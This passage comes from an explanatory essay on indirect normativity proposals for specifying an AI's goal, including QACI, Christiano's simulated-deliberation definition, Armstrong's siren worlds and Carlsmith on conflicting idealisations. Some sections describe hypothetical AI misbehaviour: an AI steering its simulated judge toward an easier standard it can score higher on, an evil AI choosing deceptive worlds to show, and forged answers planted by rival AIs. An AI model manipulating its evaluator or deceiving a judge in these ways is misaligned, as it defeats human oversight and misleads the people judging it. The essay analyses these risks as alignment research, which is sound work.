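4. It reads the answer as a mathematical function that gives every action open to the AI a score from 0 to 1. It combines the scores from all the places where it found the file, perhaps by averaging them, and the AI looks for the action with the highest result.

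The file has to be long so that it is unlikely to occur elsewhere by chance. The code that marks a genuine answer is about two billion bits long.

A week is not enough to work out what an AI should do with the world, so the person's answer can include a request to ask them again. Leake describes a person who writes notes at the end of the week, and those notes become the question for another version of the same week. This continues until a version of the person says they have finished. Repeating the week 5,200 times gives the person a century of thinking time.

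Every version of the person starts with the same memories and knows about earlier work only from the notes, so the person cannot grow old or bored over the century. They can learn only what they can write down and absorb again within a week, and the notes might fill up with ideas that are easily copied.

Accidents could also break the chain. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each week that the person falls ill or is hit by a truck, a chain of 5,200 weeks has about a 0.5% chance of reaching the end. Leake proposes asking several versions of the person at each stage, so that later versions can ignore an answer that makes no sense. If three versions work on each stage and their accidents are independent, the chance that all three fail at the same stage anywhere in the chain is about one in 190,000. But this does not protect against mistakes that all three would make, which are likely because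 they are the same person.

The search could also find the wrong answers. A different AI, built later or by aliens, might fill its part of the universe with forged answers in the right format. The definition therefore favours answers that appear soon after the question. Leake hopes that random errors will cancel out, but considers deliberate forgeries a more serious threat. The following invented scores show why:

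| Action | Real person's score | Forger's score | Average if 10% of the weight goes to forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | **0.55** |

The forger wins with only a tenth of the weight, because the real person gives moderate scores and the forger gives extreme ones. Leake suggests giving less weight to extreme scores, or using a bargaining rule that resists threats. Another unsolved problem is that someone might build a dangerous AI during one of the imagined weeks.

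QACI also covers only the action the AI finally takes, not what it does while searching for one. Leake would therefore confine the AI so strictly that its answer is its only way to affect the world. One reader objected that only an extremely capable AI could do anything useful with such a definition, and said they would prefer an AI that could start weak and gradually become more capable.

### Whether the AI can influence the judge

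Like Hibbard's repair, both definitions use a person as they were before the AI could change them. But in Christiano's version, the person simulates the AI to learn how it would behave, and Dai saw this as a way for the AI to influence them.

Suppose the person is choosing between two standards. One rewards the AI if people flourish, and the AI expects to score 0.7 on it. The other rewards the AI if people say they are flourishing, and the AI expects to score 1. The AI would score higher if its simulated behaviour persuaded the person to adopt the easier standard. Dai at first considered this a strong argument against all forms of indirect normativity.

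Another participant replied that the person should keep the AI out of the simulation while deciding on a standard, as they would need to do with any other dangerous program. Christiano expects the person to let the AI in only once they understand it well enough to do so safely. They must eventually let it in, or at least reason about what it would do, because otherwise the AI's choices could not affect the number. QACI separates the person from the AI more strictly, since the person can write a rule for scoring actions without watching the AI choose an action. Leake also fixes the first question in advance, because an AI that wrote the questions could use them to manipulate the person.

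The simulated person might also cheat the designers without any help from the AI. Dai observed that if human values are largely selfish, the person may tell the AI to serve simulated people instead of people outside the simulation.

### When the model is not the person

Christiano's definition needs a model that behaves as the person would in a setting they have never been in. In an earlier essay, *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) warned against choosing the shortest description that fits someone's behaviour. If the laws of physics are simple, the shortest description of a person may be a description of the whole universe plus directions for finding the person in it.

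To use invented numbers, a direct description of someone's brain might take a trillion bits, while a description of the universe and directions for finding the brain in it might together take only a million. The shorter description would predict the brain data perfectly, but it describes a person sitting in a scanner and doesn't clearly determine what they would do at an imaginary computer. If a more powerful agent were simulating the person, the shortest description might refer to that agent, who could then choose the answers.

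Designers could build a simplified model of the brain instead, but they would have to decide what to leave out. One critic gives the example of hunger, which could be left out because hungry people are less generous and think less clearly. But knowing what hunger feels like may be part of why people care about others who are hungry. Designers would also have to choose whose brain to use, at what age to start and how long to let the person think, and each choice could change the result.

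QACI avoids most of these decisions by keeping the person in their own body and surroundings. It still relies on a search for short programs, and the programs that find and replace the file may not do what the designers expect.

### Deliberation that drifts

A perfect model of someone might still reach conclusions that the real person would reject. One participant in the 2012 discussion compared the simulated person to a prisoner locked in a box until they answer an obvious moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could make their surroundings extremely pleasant. Others thought this created the opposite danger, since someone who can have anything they like may put off the work forever, and a lonely person, for example, might start by simulating an attractive companion.

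The person would also know that they were in a hypothetical situation. Christiano admitted that this could change the person's moral views, for instance about how much hypothetical people matter.

More thinking helps only if it moves a person toward a stable conclusion. *Morality Isn't Logical* suggests that moral reasoning may be more like a random walk, in which people's conclusions depend on the order in which they encounter arguments. Suppose each argument moves someone's view of fairness one step in either direction, with equal probability. They will typically be about 10 steps from where they started after 100 arguments, and about 100 steps away after 10,000. If moral reasoning works like this, giving a person unlimited time to deliberate makes their conclusion more arbitrary.

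Nobody has observed a person deliberating for centuries, so there is little evidence either way. Mathematicians can check an old proof and find the error, but it is less clear how someone would discover a mistake in their ethical reasoning from a thousand years earlier.

### Siren worlds

Christiano's proposal led Armstrong to consider what happens when a judge looks through a vast number of possible futures and picks the one they like best. He first imagines an evil AI that has to show people detailed designs for future worlds, along with honest instructions for creating them. The AI can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show.

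It would choose what Armstrong calls a siren world. Such a world might look strange at first, but also intriguing. As the judge looked closer, each doubt would give way to a new insight, until they felt they were learning from it what goodness really is. The suffering would be hidden in details too complex for them to check.

The argument doesn't need the AI, because a search through all possible worlds will find such a world if one is possible. Siren worlds may be rare, since they need both the suffering and the means to hide it. But Armstrong thinks that "marketing worlds" are also a danger. Everything in these worlds serves to impress the judge, though they contain no deliberate evil. They could be filled with puppets that announce their happiness all day in case someone is watching, which really happy people don't do. The worlds that look best are therefore unlikely to be the best, just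 as the answers that score highest with a learned judge may not be good.

Armstrong recommends searching less thoroughly. The person could choose at random among all the worlds that seem good enough, take the first one they find, or look only at a limited number. Suppose one world in a million is good enough, and one in a trillion is a marketing world:

| Worlds searched | Good worlds expected | Marketing worlds expected |
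|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| 33 million | 33 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |

Someone who picks the most impressive world from the largest search will almost certainly get a marketing world. If they pick at random from the worlds that pass, the chance is only about one in a million. The middle row is roughly the number of futures that 25 yes-or-no decisions could produce, which is Armstrong's example of a search large enough to be useful but small enough to be fairly safe.

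These figures assume that good worlds are much more common than deceptive ones, and nobody knows whether that is true. A critic of the proposal points out that a narrower search also finds fewer good worlds. The worlds also must not come from anything that is trying to impress the judge, so the method would fail if one of the 25 decisions were whether to switch on an AI with that goal.

### Whether the judge can take precautions

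Defenders of indirect normativity reply that the simulated people can deal with these problems. They can read about siren worlds, isolate part of their community and study how its members change, or refuse to make risky changes to themselves. If designers can foresee a problem today, people with far more time and computing power should be able to foresee it too.

Armstrong accepts that this is useful but doesn't think it is enough. He came up with some of the problems himself, and is not confident that an idealised version of someone else would think of them, or would do so before that person had changed. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone notices the problems, but would also expose the group to social pressure. He would rather solve the problems about values now, while we still have values we trust, and leave technical problems to the simulated people.

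One participant in that exchange took a middle position, arguing that designers do not need a complete theory of human values, only enough understanding to give the simulated people the most important warnings at the start. This is the most plausible version of the reply, but it still requires the first person to be careful before anyone can help them. A critic of Christiano's proposal observed that this person would have to build a productive society from nothing while keeping its values and their own from drifting.

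### Idealisations that disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person *because* an idealised version of them would value it. He argues that, even if no one makes a mistake, the outcome of idealising a person cannot show which way of idealising them was correct. A good judge of the time is someone whose answers match the actual time, but on this view there is no independent fact about the person's values for the idealised version's answers to match.

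Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns generous readers into egoists. A generous person who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it they will think it showed them the truth. "Full information" does not settle whether they should read it, or whether that should be before or after other books that would change how they respond to it.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a field of happy puppies instead. It cannot explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. He has no obvious way to tell whether it has seen something precious or become alien to him.

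The person's own attitudes might determine which idealisation counts, as their higher-order standards do in Ku's program. But people can be torn about how they want to change, and can be wrong about it. It is also unclear why a wish about one's desires should always outrank the desires themselves. Asking which idealisation an idealised person would choose is circular. Almost any process could also pass that test, since a successfully brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

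A parliament does not avoid the problem, because someone has to allocate the seats. Suppose some versions of a person have read the novel and others have not, and they rate three futures from 0 to 10:

| Future | Egoists' rating | Altruists' rating | Average with half the seats each | Average if egoists have 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a good life | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |
| Everything goes to the person | 10 | 0 | 5 | **8** |
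| Everything goes to others | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The share of egoists depends on how many of the simulated lives include the novel, and the person's brain does not specify that number.

Different idealisations might still converge if each were thorough enough. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would converge in what they want. But in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects the book's account of how reason can criticise the things people want for their own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Carlsmith thinks convergence is possible but not guaranteed.

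He also thinks some vagueness is tolerable. There are bald people, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes to be bald. Similarly, few of a person's idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. He concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority as the actual person decides to give them.

That may be good advice for someone deciding how to live, since they can listen to several imagined advisers and change their mind later. The designers of an AI with a fixed goal have to choose in advance. They could reduce the risk by having the AI choose the future whose lowest rating is highest. In the table, that future is the good life for everyone, however many egoists there are. But a single bizarre idealisation that gave this future a 0 would block it, so the designers would still have to decide which idealisations to leave out.
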